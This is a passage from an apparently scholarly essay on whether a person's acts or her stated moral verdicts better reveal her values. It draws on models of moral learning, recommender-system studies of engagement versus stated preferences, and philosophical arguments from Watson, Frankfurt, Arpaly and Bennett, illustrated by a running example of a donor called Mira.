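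These worst cases show that some reward functions would mislead the program badly, not that most would. Skalse and Abate suggest that restricting the range of candidate reward functions might avoid some of the problem, if the range still includes the true one. They also criticise Hong and colleagues for measuring error by the distance between reward values, because two reward functions can be close by that measure and still rank behaviour in opposite ways.

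A correct model of someone's bias can make her mistakes informative. *Human irrationality* (2021) describes a person near a dangerous hole, with a larger reward on one side of it. A perfectly rational person would move away from the hole regardless of which side the larger reward was on, so her movement would not reveal its location. An over-optimistic person would take the risk and head for the larger reward, so an observer who knew about her optimism could infer where it was.

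An observer who misjudges the bias can be badly misled, as Mira's longer record of 30 gifts on a hundred occasions shows. Suppose two analysts agree that β is 1 and that temptation pulls her towards keeping her money, but one puts the pull at 0.8 units and the other at 1 unit. Her acts then favour keeping by about 90 to 1 for the first analyst, but giving by about 30 to 1 for the second. If she gave at the same rate on another hundred occasions, both analysts would become more certain of their conflicting conclusions.

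## Applications to moral learning and recommender systems

Psychologists have modelled how children learn moral values from adults' actions and moral judgments. Recommender systems choose which posts or videos to show each user, and the engineers who build them have vast records of what people click on but much smaller records of what people say they want. In both fields, modellers have to decide how much to trust each source.

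### A model of moral learning

Kleiman-Weiner, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2017), in *Learning a commonsense moral theory*, ask how a child could learn to weigh different people's interests against each other. Adults rarely explain their principles or how they weigh them. The child mostly observes particular choices and judgments, yet she develops views about how to treat people she has never met.

At the simplest level of the model, a person cares only about her own welfare. At the next level, she also cares about other people's:

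value of an outcome = (1 − γ) × own welfare + γ × Σ αⱼ × welfare of person j

Here γ (gamma) is the weight on other people as a whole, and αⱼ is the weight on person j. Further levels repeat this step, so she also cares about anyone those people care about.

A child could not learn a separate α for every pair of people. The model therefore derives each α from a few kinds of relationship:

αⱼ = φⱼ + Σ wₚ × fₚ(j)

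fₚ(j) is 1 if relationship p holds with person j and 0 if it doesn't, and wₚ is the weight on that relationship. The relationships are kinship, membership in the same group, a history of mutual help, membership in the same wider community of cooperators, and simply being a person. Another weight, on oneself, determines γ. φⱼ covers personal attachments that the principles don't explain.

For example, suppose a woman's γ is 0.5 and she puts a weight of 0.3 on kin and 0.1 on everyone. Her brother then counts for 0.4 and a stranger for 0.1. She would give up 10 units of her own welfare for her brother to gain 30, because the result is worth 1 unit to her. She would not do it for a stranger, because the result would be worth −3.5.

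The inference is hierarchical, with acts and judgments at the bottom, each person's weights above them, and the average weights of that person's group at the top. The learner estimates the individual and group weights together by Bayes' rule, so what she learns about some members of a group helps her interpret the next one. In a simulated society of 20 people in two groups, the learner mostly observed her own relatives and group. She soon estimated their weights well but remained uncertain about outsiders even after many observations.

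The learner also has to choose values of her own. In the model, she moves towards the values of people she cares about, and she revises her principles when they conflict with her attachments. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues give the example of a homophobic father who learns that his child is gay and may then put less weight on group membership. They simulated generations of people who started by favouring kin and their own group. When a quarter of each generation formed an attachment to someone chosen at random, impartial values dominated after three generations. When people formed attachments mostly to those they already met often, this took about ten. When people did not revise their principles, values hardly changed.

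#### People whose acts and judgments disagree

The simulations generate every act and judgment with the same choice formula and the same β of 5. The model therefore gives equal weight to an act and a judgment about the same trade-off, and treats any difference between them as noise.

This rule pools Mira's acts and answers, as the product rule did earlier. With β at 5, the best estimate is that she values giving only 0.08 units more than keeping, so she would seem almost indifferent. But three of her acts and nine of her answers favoured giving, and if one rule had produced all twenty choices, a split at least that uneven would occur only about 2 per cent of the time.

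The model allows for inner conflict only in the learner. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues assume that the people she observes have already settled their values. They mention, however, that someone in the father's position might live with the inconsistency, or weaken his feelings for his child instead of changing his principles. A child who watched him while the conflict lasted would see affectionate acts and hear hostile judgments, and the model would average them.

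Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues discuss statements of principle only as a possible extension. They suggest treating "Family comes first!" as a constraint that the weight on kin must exceed the other weights. If the constraint allows for no error, one such statement would outweigh any number of acts. They also sketch a penalty for any act that breaks a rule, regardless of its consequences.

In *A Computational Model of Commonsense Moral Decision Making*, Kim, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2018) build on this account of moral learning to design autonomous vehicles. Their model learns from people's moral judgments, so it does not have to weigh judgments against conduct.

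### Trusting one signal as an anchor

Most recommender systems rank posts by predicted engagement, such as clicks, replies and viewing time. Someone has to decide how much a reply counts relative to a click, and a reply may express anger rather than approval. Milli, Belli and Hardt (2020), in *From Optimizing Engagement to Measuring Value*, propose estimating the probability that a user values an item, given everything the user did with it. They treat value as a hidden variable, V, which is 1 if the user values the item and 0 otherwise. They applied the method to notifications that Twitter sent to millions of users.

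1. Choose an anchor, which is one signal whose meaning the designer takes as known. They chose the "See less often" button and assumed that nobody presses it on a tweet they value, so P(V = 1 | pressed) = 0.
2. Draw a network of which behaviours depend on which others. For example, a user has to click on or open a notification before replying.
3. Set the overall share of notifications that users value, here one half. Then estimate how often users click on or open the valued and the unvalued ones. Milli and colleagues did this by comparing random notifications with ones that an algorithm had chosen, on the assumption that users valued none of the former and half of the latter.
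4. Use the anchor to calculate the probability of value for each combination of behaviours.

The method requires three assumptions about the anchor. Whether the user values the item must affect the chance of a press, whatever else the user has done. No other behaviour may depend on the press. Once a user has pressed the button, the steps leading up to it must not change what the press implies about value.

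As a simplified example of the last step, suppose users value 500 of 1,000 notifications and press the button on 50 of the other 500. Each press then represents ten unvalued notifications. If users replied to 100 notifications and pressed the button on two of those, they did not value about 20 of the 100. A reply therefore implies an 80 per cent chance that the user valued the notification.

The calculation fails if some behaviours make users more likely to press the button for reasons unrelated to value. For example, users often click on a notification to see what it is before rejecting it. If they pressed the button on 12 of 100 notifications they had clicked on, the calculation would imply that they did not value 120 of the 100, which gives a negative probability of value.

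Milli and colleagues got many negative results of this kind when they assumed all behaviours were independent once value was fixed. The table shows the probability of value inferred from single behaviours under three versions of their model, with negative results set to zero.

| Behaviour | All behaviours independent | No link from clicking or opening to the button | Full model |
|---|---|---|---|
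| Clicking | 0 | 0.316 | 0.652 |
| Watching a video | 0 | 0.254 | 0.772 |
| Replying | 0.358 | 0.570 | 0.932 |
| Lingering over 12 seconds | 0 | 0.245 | 0.948 |

In the middle version, most behaviours reduced the probability below its starting value of 0.5, as if clicking on a tweet were a sign of dislike. Milli and colleagues found that users were more likely to press the button after clicking or opening, so they added this link to the network.

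The full model gives plausible results, but Milli and colleagues also used plausibility to test it. They expected every behaviour except opting out of notifications to count in favour of value, and they revised the network when one didn't. They recommend further checks, such as testing whether the inferred value predicts users' survey answers.

In this model, the anchor overrides all other evidence. If a user lingers over a tweet, replies to it and then presses "See less often", then under the model she did not value it. This is a normative assumption of the kind that Armstrong and Mindermann describe, and the designer has to defend it on other grounds. Milli and colleagues rejected the favourite button as an anchor because people also use it to bookmark tweets or to end conversations. Pressing the button they chose is both an act that affects later notifications and an expression of judgment.

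### Users with inconsistent preferences

In *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) explain why a platform with good intentions could still make its users worse off. They give the example of a party guest who empties a bowl of crisps while hoping that the host won't refill it. Their model divides a user into an impulsive "system 1" and a forward-looking "system 2", and defines the user's real preferences as those of system 2.

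The user views one item after another. After each item, there is a probability q that system 2 still wants more. Once it has had enough, the user should leave, but system 1 makes her view another item with probability p, each time it has the chance. Kleinberg and colleagues call p the "moreishness" of the content. If an item is worth v on average while system 2 is interested, and the time it takes is worth W elsewhere, then

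expected value to the user = (v − W) / (1 − q) − pW / (1 − p)

expected number of items = 1 / (1 − q) + p / (1 − p)

In each formula, the first term describes the part of the visit that system 2 wants, and the second describes the part that only system 1 wants. If the total value would be negative, system 2 keeps the user away from the platform. The table gives examples in which v is 3 and W is 1.

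| Content | q | p | Items viewed | Value to the user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.5 | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| Interesting for longer | 0.67 | 0 | 3 | 6 |
| More moreish | 0.5 | 0.5 | 3 | 3 |
| Very moreish | 0.5 | 0.8 | 6 | 0 |

Both changes to the original content raise the number of items from two to three, but one leaves the user better off and the other leaves her worse off. A platform that only counts items can't tell the two apart. If it keeps making the content more moreish, engagement rises until p reaches 0.8, and beyond that the user suddenly quits.

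Kleinberg and colleagues prove that when the most engaging content isn't the best for users, it must either be more moreish than the best content or hold users' interest for longer while giving them less value per item. A long series of instructional videos does the second if one short video would have been enough. When no content is very moreish and all of it is about equally valuable, engagement is a good guide to value.

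They suggest using surveys to find out which situation a platform is in. Survey answers are too scarce to rank every item, but they can show whether satisfaction rises or falls as visits get longer. A platform could also ask users how many items they want to view. A user of the "more moreish" content would say two but view three, and the difference would reveal that p is 0.5.

This model treats some conduct as better evidence than other conduct. System 2 decides whether to visit the platform, so that decision is good evidence of what the user wants, while her behaviour during a visit may not be. For Mira, a decision at home to set up a monthly payment might similarly deserve more weight than a refusal to give at a collection box.

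The result still depends on which acts the analyst calls impulsive. Suppose Mira's impulses only make her keep her money, and she otherwise follows her values without error. Under H2 she would then never give, so a single gift would prove H1. If her impulses instead only make her give, perhaps because the collector looks hopeful, a single refusal would prove H2.

### An audit of Twitter's ranking

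In *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025) measured how far engagement and stated preferences diverge on Twitter. In February 2023, they recruited 806 US users. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's engagement-based ranking would have shown each person. The researchers also collected the ten most recent tweets from accounts the person followed. They shuffled the two sets together and asked the person about every tweet, including whether they wanted to see tweets like it.

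The next table compares Twitter's ranking with the chronological feed. The differences are in standard deviations, a measure of how much answers vary from tweet to tweet.

| Outcome | Effect of Twitter's ranking |
|---|---|
| Wanting to see such tweets, all tweets | +0.06 |
| Wanting to see such tweets, political tweets | −0.18 |
| Anger expressed, all tweets | +0.47 |
| Anger expressed, political tweets | +0.75 |
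| Hostility to the other political side | +0.24 |
| Reader's feelings about the other side | −0.17 |

Twitter's own experiments had found that its ranking made people spend more time on the platform. When asked, however, people said they liked its choices only slightly better overall, and liked its political choices less than the chronological ones. The comparison feed contained only accounts that each person followed, so the choice of whom to follow does not explain the extra anger.

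In an exploratory analysis, Milli and colleagues built a third feed from users' stated preferences. They took the roughly 20 tweets each person had rated, scored them 1 for "yes", 0 for "indifferent" and −1 for "no", and kept the ten with the highest scores. This feed contained less anger, partisanship and hostility between political sides than Twitter's.

But almost all of the improvement came from removing tweets by the other side and tweets hostile to the reader's own side, while hostility towards the other side stayed at about the same level. Milli and colleagues note that other researchers found the opposite on Facebook for groups defined by race or religion, where ranking by stated preferences reduced the bias. Political favouritism may therefore be partly deliberate, in which case asking people to reflect will not remove it. When Milli and colleagues broke ties in favour of tweets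 without partisan hostility, the resulting feed contained much less of it without showing people more of their own side.

The third feed drew on a very small pool, and engagement ranking had already selected about half of it. Readers might accept civil tweets from opponents if there were any to choose from. The participants were younger and more Democratic than Twitter users overall. The audit covered their feeds for only a short period, so it does not show how people or content would change under a different ranking.

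### Recent studies and deployments

Many platforms already combine the two kinds of evidence. The audit cites a workshop with experts from seven major platforms, who agreed that many platforms had trained models to predict survey answers and used the predictions in ranking, and that this can help retain users. Engagement still dominates, partly because survey answers are rare. *What News Recommendation Research Did (But Mostly Didn't) Teach Us* (2025) describes a news platform that depends on surveys to learn about readers who seldom click, but very few users engaged with its weekly surveys.

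*Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation* (2026) uses a few questionnaire answers to interpret a much larger record of behaviour. It treats the answers as reflecting users' true satisfaction, so they play the same role as the anchor on Twitter. *Functional Misalignment in Human-AI Interactions on Digital Platforms* (2026) gives one reason to rank behaviour below questionnaire answers, arguing that clicks and views mostly record fast, emotional reactions.

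*You Know What You Will Like* (2026) reports that on the film website MovieLens, a person's guess at how she would rate a particular film predicted her later rating better than all the website's machine signals combined. Adding the guess to those signals cut the error by a quarter. Both the guess and the rating are statements, though, so the result shows that people can predict their own verdicts, but not whether those verdicts are a better guide to their values than what they watch.

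How researchers define a gap also affects what they find. In *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (2026), young adults used a mock news feed and then divided ten coins among its posts to show what they would like in an ideal feed. The researchers counted a gap when someone engaged with low-quality news but gave it one coin or none. This definition would not count someone who gave several coins to serious news but ignored it in the feed.

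Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026), in *Value misalignment in X’s feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, come closest to using moral evidence. They compared the basic values that 715 American users of X (formerly Twitter) said they held, such as caring, tradition and achievement, with the values expressed in posts, as labelled by a language model. They measured agreement with a rank correlation, which is 1 for identical rankings, 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for opposite ones.

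Posts from accounts that people followed agreed moderately with the followers' stated values (0.30). The ones that X's algorithm promoted tended to disagree with those values (−0.15), more so for Democrats (−0.23) than for Republicans (−0.04). In a replication, the figure for Republicans was slightly positive.

Posts that people liked or reposted agreed with their stated values, with correlations between 0.22 and 0.41. Posts that they replied to did not agree on average for Democrats (−0.07) and barely did for Republicans (0.06). Epstein and colleagues suggest that people reply to argue with posts they dislike, and that the algorithm responds by showing them more such posts. X reportedly gives a predicted reply up to 27 times the weight of a predicted like. Their explanation is untested, and replies made up only 6.8 per cent of recorded engagement.

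The anchor model, by contrast, treated a reply as strong evidence of value. The two results don't strictly conflict, because someone may want to see a post that offends her values so that she can answer it. But a user who enjoys arguing has no reason to press "See less often", so the anchor would not record her disapproval.

### What carries over to moral evidence

The clearest lesson for moral evidence is that different kinds of conduct each need their own β. Following an account and replying in anger are both conduct, yet they agree with people's stated values to very different degrees. An analyst of Mira's record should likewise separate planned gifts from hurried refusals. Mira may also do some things only to gather information, such as reading a charity's leaflet before deciding against it, and these acts need the same care as clicks made before pressing the button.

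The anchor method can also use a few verdicts to interpret many acts, without giving the acts more weight just because there are more of them. An analyst could anchor on regret, assuming that Mira values giving whenever she later says she should have given. If she mostly regretted hurried refusals and seldom regretted considered ones, the hurried ones would count for less. But the method works only if regret is equally reliable however the refusal came about, and Mira may regret only the refusals that someone else noticed.

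Moral learning lacks the statistical resources that Twitter had. Twitter had millions of users and could send some notifications at random to help separate valued from unvalued ones. Nobody has a comparable set of moral choices that Mira is known not to value. A button press is also private and changes what the user will see, which gives the user a reason to answer truthfully. Mira gives up nothing by answering an interviewer, and her answer may earn her approval.

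Moral learning also has a different target from recommendation. A recommender system is supposed to serve its user, so her satisfaction is a reasonable measure of success. But Mira may be perfectly satisfied after keeping her £20 and still think she ought to have given it, so a survey of how happy she was with her decision would miss her moral verdict. The Twitter audit didn't collect moral verdicts either, since a person can want to see a tweet without thinking it right to post it or right for a platform to promote it.

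## Arguments over whether conduct or endorsement should weigh more

We cannot tell from observation alone whether Mira's acts or her answers reflect her values, so anyone who trusts one over the other needs an argument for doing so. Economists have traditionally given more weight to conduct, while philosophers are divided.

### Costly acts and cheap talk

Economists in the revealed preference tradition, which Paul Samuelson began in 1938, infer what people want from what they choose and give little weight to what they say.

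1. Giving £20 costs Mira £20, while telling an interviewer that giving is better costs her nothing.
2. People accept a cost only for something they value more than what they give up.
3. When an answer costs nothing, a weak motive such as politeness can decide it.
4. Her acts are therefore better evidence of her values than her answers.

Taken literally, this argument supports H1, because only Mira's three gifts cost her money, and each refusal left her £20 better off. A defender can reply that someone who values giving loses something she cares about whenever she keeps the money. But anyone who dislikes lying also loses something by answering insincerely. The argument then reduces to the plausible claim that people usually have more at stake when they act than when they answer.

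The second premise is weaker. Watson (1975), in *Free Agency*, distinguishes what a person most strongly wants from what she most values. In one of his examples, a squash player who is losing badly wants to smash his racquet into his opponent's face, though he doesn't think injuring his opponent would be good in any way. Similarly, an addict may spend his rent on a drug he wishes he had never tried. The expense is evidence of how strong his craving is, not of how much he values the drug.

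Defenders of conduct can make a more modest claim, which Watson accepts. If someone is never inclined to act on a supposed value, even in suitable circumstances, that is evidence that she does not hold it. Conduct can therefore discredit a verdict without having more weight in general. Mira's three gifts are enough to pass this test. Since the test requires only an inclination, someone who reached for her purse but then decided not to give might pass too.

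### Huckleberry Finn

Another argument for conduct is that people sometimes respond to moral reasons that their own verdicts don't reflect. The standard example comes from Mark Twain's novel about Huckleberry Finn, a boy travelling down the Mississippi on a raft with Jim, who has run away from slavery. As they approach free territory, Huck feels guilty about robbing Jim's owner, who never did him any harm. He decides to turn Jim in and sets off in a canoe, while Jim calls after him that Huck is his only friend. Two slave hunters then ask Huck whether the man on his raft is black or white. He tries to tell them the truth, but can't, and says "white". Afterwards he despises himself for being weak.

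Bennett (1974), in *The Conscience of Huckleberry Finn*, points out that all of Huck's reasons favor turning Jim in. Huck has arguments about property and about what he owes Jim's owner, and he has only a sick feeling against them. Bennett calls this feeling sympathy and says it is not a judgment about what Huck ought to do.

Bennett does not think sympathy should always win such conflicts. He compares Huck with Heinrich Himmler, who ran the Nazi concentration camps. Himmler regarded mass murder as a painful duty and praised his men for carrying it out while remaining "decent fellows". He acted on his principles despite suffering nausea and stomach convulsions, which his doctor attributed to this inner conflict. Bennett concludes that people should use their sympathies to test their principles, and rely on their principles when their sympathies fail them.

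Arpaly (2002), in *Moral Worth*, makes a stronger claim for Huck's conduct.

1. Someone acts for a moral reason if the features that make an act right move her to do it, even if she doesn't believe that they make it right.
2. During the journey Huck keeps noticing, without ever thinking it through, that Jim is a person like himself.
3. This perception is a large part of what stops him from turning Jim in.
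4. His conduct therefore responds to a moral reason that his verdict misses.

Arpaly says that many people act against the principles they profess. She describes a student who waves a copy of *Atlas Shrugged* and preaches selfishness but loses sleep helping his classmates. An analyst who learned only from the student's verdicts would conclude that he cared only about himself.

Readers may side with Huck's conduct simply because slavery was wrong, which is a reason to approve of what he did but not evidence of what he valued. Another of Arpaly's examples shows this difference. Joseph Goebbels, the Nazi propaganda minister, had attacks of compassion for the regime's victims, which he blamed on fatigue and stress and usually overcame easily. Suppose that one evening he is too tired to resist and lets a Jewish acquaintance leave Germany. Like Huck, he does the right thing against his own verdict,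 but his act reveals only a shallow concern. Huck's concern seems deeper because he didn't have to be tired or drunk to act on it.

Arpaly suggests judging how much someone cares about something by what it takes to stop her from acting on that concern, what she notices and how she feels. By this standard, a single act is weak evidence of how much she cares unless the analyst knows something about the circumstances.

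#### The rest of the novel

In *Huckleberry Finn's Conscience*, Clarke (2020) objects that Bennett and Arpaly both neglect the end of the book. Huck and his friend Tom Sawyer find Jim locked in a cabin and could easily free him, but they spend three weeks acting out an escape in the style of Tom's favourite adventure novels. They fill the cabin with rats, snakes and spiders, and hide a piece of a brass candlestick in Jim's food, which badly damages his teeth. Huck is pleased with how well the candlestick worked. He never questions slavery, and he shows no particular concern for the dozen or so other slaves he meets after the scene with the slave hunters.

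Huck's sympathies are also less reliable than Bennett suggests. When Jim talks about rescuing his children from slavery, Huck feels sorry for their owner, a man he has never met. Clarke concludes that the prejudices of Huck's society have shaped his feelings as well as his principles.

Clarke suggests instead that Huck lied to the slave hunters because he had come to think that Jim deserved somewhat better treatment than other slaves, without recognising him as an equal. In Bayesian terms, Clarke's and Arpaly's explanations give the lie a similar probability, so it is little evidence for either over the other. Huck's later behaviour favours Clarke's explanation. Towards the end of the novel, Huck decides that Jim is "white inside", which allows him to make an exception for Jim and keep his general view of black people.

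A defender of Arpaly can reply that her argument requires only that someone could act as she describes, and Clarke does not dispute this. But his objection about evidence still applies to real people, whose reasons are at least as hard to establish as Huck's. Arpaly herself says that conduct is an imperfect guide to what people care about. For example, a professor who won't stop to chat may value friendship as much as anyone but have a tenure decision coming up. Learning what someone cares about from conduct therefore requires observing many acts in different circumstances, but all ten of Mira's acts were responses to the same request.

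### Motives that people disown

The case for endorsement starts from the observation that people do not endorse all their own motives. Frankfurt (1971), in *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person*, argues that humans, apparently unlike other animals, can want to have different desires from the ones they have. His best-known example is an addict who takes a drug but does not want his craving to control what he does. Rostbøll, discussing Frankfurt's work, explains that this addict can meaningfully say that the force moving him is not his own. A second addict, whom Frankfurt calls a "wanton", does not care whether the craving moves him. Both take the drug, so their conduct does not show this difference.

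One can turn this into an argument about evidence.

1. The desire that moves someone to act may be one that she does not want to act on.
2. In that case, her act is evidence that she has the desire, but not that she stands behind it.
3. Her endorsements express what she stands behind.
4. When the two conflict, her endorsements are therefore better evidence of her values.

Watson objects that a desire about a desire is still only a desire. If Mira wants to keep her money and also wants not to be moved by that wish, she has two competing desires, and it is unclear why the second should have more authority. Frankfurt answers that a person can commit herself so decisively to one desire that no further question arises. Watson considers this arbitrary if it only means that she refuses to consider the question further.

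Watson appeals to judgments about what is worth doing rather than to desires about desires. He identifies a person's values with the principles and goals that she would describe, in a cool moment and without deceiving herself, as part of a good and defensible life. This gives endorsement a better claim to authority, but it also disqualifies many verdicts. A strong desire can lead someone, while it lasts, to judge something worthwhile that she would have dismissed an hour earlier. Upbringing can have a similar effect. Someone may see no good reason to stay married but still feel averse to divorce and call it wicked. Watson says that wanting something because of one's upbringing is not the same as valuing it.

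The argument's third premise is therefore false for many verdicts. Mira said "giving" nine times, but the record does not show whether she was calm, had thought about it or would defend the answer if challenged. Without knowing more, the analyst cannot tell whether her verdicts are endorsements.

Huck poses a problem for this position too. He sincerely thinks he ought to turn Jim in, and he can explain why. By Watson's definition, respect for slave-owners' property could well be one of Huck's values. A defender of endorsement might say that a verdict should count only if Huck would still hold it after proper reflection. Clarke also emphasises reflection, and thinks Huck lost his best chance of recognising that slavery was wrong when he gave up deliberating about right and wrong. But Clarke admits that deliberation might not have changed Huck's mind. An analyst also can't observe the verdict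 Huck would have reached after reflection, and would have to predict it.

### What people do and what they ought to do

Tae Wan Kim, John Hooker and Thomas Donaldson object to deriving ethical principles from observed behaviour. They argue that observations establish only what people do, which does not by itself establish what they ought to do. For instance, tax evasion would not become right if most people in a town practised it.

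This argument doesn't favour endorsement over conduct, because Mira's saying that giving is better is also merely a fact about her. Neither her acts nor her answers can establish that she ought to give. But what she values is at least partly a fact about her, and both can be evidence of it.

A defender of endorsement could reply that sincere moral verdicts are more direct evidence of a person's moral standards than conduct is, because a moral verdict is about what ought to be done. Someone who walks past a collection box may be thinking about lunch rather than whether they ought to give.

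### Weighting by cause

Another position is that neither conduct nor verdicts deserve more weight in general. When the two disagree, the cause may have distorted the acts, the verdicts or both. If the analyst can identify the cause from further evidence, they should give less weight to whatever it distorted.

If Mira kept her money because she was tempted, her acts should count for less. Evidence of temptation would include giving more when she decides a week ahead, or regretting her refusals the next day. But temptation can also distort her verdicts by influencing her judgment, as Watson describes. An answer she gives with the money in her hand should therefore count for less than one she gives well before or well after the collection.

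**Inability.** If Mira had no money to give, her refusals are not evidence of her values, while her verdicts keep their full weight. Psychological inability is harder to detect than a lack of money. Watson describes the desires behind compulsive behaviour, such as a kleptomaniac's stealing, as largely independent of what the person judges to be worth doing, but he says that his distinction between wanting and valuing is not enough to separate compulsion from ordinary weakness of will. One possible test is whether a stronger incentive would have changed the act, since a person who would have resisted with a police officer watching was probably able to resist.

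A wish to look good reduces the weight of verdicts, and of any acts that other people can see. Anonymous answers and unobserved gifts would help to reveal this wish. Some people also want to look good to themselves, and they may put a lot of effort into it. Arpaly discusses Flaubert's Madame Bovary, who sews clothes for the poor after an unhappy love affair, then loses interest in orphans when her next lover appears. Her charity took work, but it came from an infatuation with the idea of being good. In such cases, whether the conduct lasts is the best evidence of what the person values.

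If Mira has never seen a collection like the one she is judging, her verdict should count for less, and the analyst can check whether it changes once she has seen one. Experience can force someone to revise a principle. Bennett's example is the poet Wilfred Owen, who began the First World War as an enthusiastic soldier and became almost a pacifist. But vivid experience can also mislead. Bennett describes a sick child who clings to his mother and screams when she tries to hand him to the doctor. If her child's screams lead her to keep the doctor away, someone out of earshot may be a better judge of what she should do. An act in unfamiliar circumstances may therefore need less weight too.

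Inherited prejudice can affect a person's conduct or their verdicts, and whichever it affects gets less weight. It affected Huck's verdict and, if Clarke is right, his sympathies as well. Arpaly mentions people with liberal opinions who cross the road when they see someone of another race, and their prejudice affects their conduct. An analyst can look for prejudice by changing a feature that should make no difference, such as the ethnicity of the people Mira's gift would help, and checking whether her acts or answers change.

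Choosing those features is itself a moral judgment. Bennett says that by a "bad morality" he can only mean one whose principles he deeply disapproves of. A slave-owner who studied Huck would have thought Huck's principles sound and his lie a moment of weakness, and so would have given less weight to his conduct instead.

#### The causes applied to Mira

The next table shows how each diagnosis would affect Mira's record. Both β values are 1 unless otherwise noted, and the adjustment sizes are only illustrative.

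| Suspected cause | Adjustment | What the whole record favours |
|---|---|---|
| None | None | Giving, by 55 to 1 |
| Temptation | Her acts have a pull of 1 unit towards keeping | Giving, by about 4,200 to 1 |
| Inability | Four of the seven refusals do not count | Giving, by about 3,000 to 1 |
| Wish to look good | Her answers have a pull of 1 unit towards "giving" | Keeping, by 1.4 to 1 |
| Unfamiliar case | β for verdicts falls to 0.25 | Keeping, by 7 to 1 |
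| Inherited rule that she would not defend | Her verdicts do not count | Keeping, by 55 to 1 |

The analyst can test some of these diagnoses because they lead to different predictions. If Mira values giving and the temptation disappears when she decides at home, she should give 73 per cent of the time there, compared with 50 per cent at the collection box. If she values keeping and wants to look good, she should answer "giving" 50 per cent of the time to an interviewer but 27 per cent on an anonymous form.

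Such tests can show that something influenced Mira, but not that the influence was a distortion. Suppose she does give more when she decides at home. Perhaps she is free of temptation there, or perhaps she appreciates what £20 is worth to her only when she has to hand it over at the box. The analyst would discount her refusals at the box if the first explanation is right, and her decisions at home if the second is.

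A defender of weighting by cause can reply that many cases are much less controversial than this one. Hardly anyone would count a refusal as evidence of a person's values if that person had no money. Finding out why Mira refused each time would therefore settle part of the disagreement about her, even if her other refusals remained in dispute.

### Two objectives

All the positions so far assume that Mira has one set of values, which at least one of the sources misrepresents. Some economists have questioned this assumption. John Harsanyi distinguished people's personal preferences, which may favour themselves and those close to them, from their ethical preferences, which they form by considering everyone's interests impartially. In *Rational Fools* (1977), Amartya Sen criticised economists for using a single ranking to represent a person's interests, her choices and her view of what should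 be done. He distinguished sympathy, in which other people's suffering makes someone feel worse, from commitment, in which she acts on a principle even though another choice would leave her better off.

These distinctions suggest an argument against using a single objective.

1. A person can rank the same options differently from a personal and an ethical point of view, without making a mistake in either.
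2. Her acts depend on both rankings, but her moral verdicts depend mainly on the ethical one.
3. A model with a single objective will therefore treat some accurate evidence as error.

In a simple model with two linked objectives, giving is better than keeping by e units in Mira's ethical ranking, and keeping is better than giving by p units in her personal ranking. She gives her verdicts according to e alone. When she acts, she puts a weight of m on the ethical ranking and 1 − m on the personal one:

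advantage of giving when she acts = m × e − (1 − m) × p

With β at 1, Mira's verdicts imply that e is 2.2, and her acts imply that giving has an advantage of −0.85. Her record is about 60 times as probable under this model as under the best single value for both sources, which was 0.4. Some of that improvement comes from the model's extra freedom, but the model can also explain the gap between her verdicts and her acts without treating her as dishonest or weak-willed.

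Her record does not determine m and p separately. If m is 0.1, p is about 1.2, so moral considerations hardly move her and she mildly prefers to keep her money. If m is 0.5, p is about 3.9, so moral considerations move her much more, but she also wants the money much more.

A researcher could distinguish these cases by letting Mira decide whether £20 of the research budget goes to the charity or stays in the budget. As long as she didn't care about the budget, her personal ranking would favour neither option. With β still at 1, she would choose the charity 75 per cent of the time if m is 0.5, but only 55 per cent if m is 0.1.

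One objection is that a single objective can fit the same record if it includes the value of saying certain things. Mira might value both keeping her money and saying that she ought to give it away. But her answers would then no longer be evidence of what she thinks about giving. The two-objective model keeps them as evidence by assuming that her moral verdicts are sincere, which the record cannot confirm.

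Mira ranks giving above keeping ethically, but she ranks keeping higher overall when she acts. Even if the model is right, it doesn't settle which she values more, because the weight m measures how much her ethical ranking influences her actions, not how much that ranking should count when someone asks what her values are.

The model also leaves open whether Mira's preference for keeping the money is a value or a temptation, because the same numbers fit both cases. Watson describes two men who both have sexual desires. One decides to be celibate but thinks he is giving up something good. The other believes his desires are the work of the devil and sees nothing in favour of satisfying them. If Mira resembles the first man, p represents something she values, but if she resembles the second, it represents a pull that she disowns.

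Two objectives may still be too few. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, argue that preferences do not capture the full meaning of human values, and that numerical scales leave out values that have no common measure. Mira, for example, might think that giving is generous and keeping is prudent, but have no rate at which she would trade one for the other.

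If she were exactly indifferent between the two options, a small improvement to one, such as an extra £1 for the charity, should lead her to choose it, but it may make no difference if she can't compare them. Her choices are so noisy, though, that a researcher would need very many observations to detect the effect of £1.

### Leaving the weight open

An analyst who finds none of these arguments decisive can treat the weight of each source as uncertain, on the grounds that a fixed weight would imply more confidence than the arguments justify. The analyst should assign a probability to each explanation of the gap, work out what the record implies under each, and combine the results. He can then ask Mira for information that would help distinguish the explanations. MIRD, by contrast, does not account for why the sources disagree.

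Suppose the analyst considers only two explanations, temptation and a wish to look good, each with a pull of one unit. If he starts by treating the two explanations as equally probable, and H1 and H2 as equally probable, the probability that Mira values giving is 0.89. If he instead starts by treating a wish to look good as ten times as probable as temptation, it falls to 0.59. The assumed strengths of the pulls matter even more. With equal starting probabilities but a pull of 3.2 units towards the respectable answer, the probability is 0.16. The analyst therefore still needs evidence about how strong each influence was.

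Consulting Mira is an obvious way to get it, but whatever she says will be another verdict, which brings back the regress of meta-preferences.

Part of the reply is that Mira's answers need not all share the same errors. If she answers anonymously, for example, she has less reason to try to impress anyone. The analyst could also show her her record and ask her to explain it. If she says that her refusals were lapses and sets up a monthly payment to the charity, she has backed her verdict with an act that costs her money and that she had time to think about. Her explanation deserves less weight if she calls them lapses but changes nothing.

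However, showing Mira her record may change her values instead of revealing them. A list of seven refusals could embarrass her into caring more about the charity. Her later gifts would then reflect her new values and be poor evidence of what she valued when she refused.

This approach also isn't neutral if Mira's considered explanation always settles the matter, because it then puts endorsement above conduct. One defense is that they are her values and she has more right than anyone else to interpret them. But Huck, if asked on the raft, would have said that his conscience was right and that protecting Jim was a weakness.
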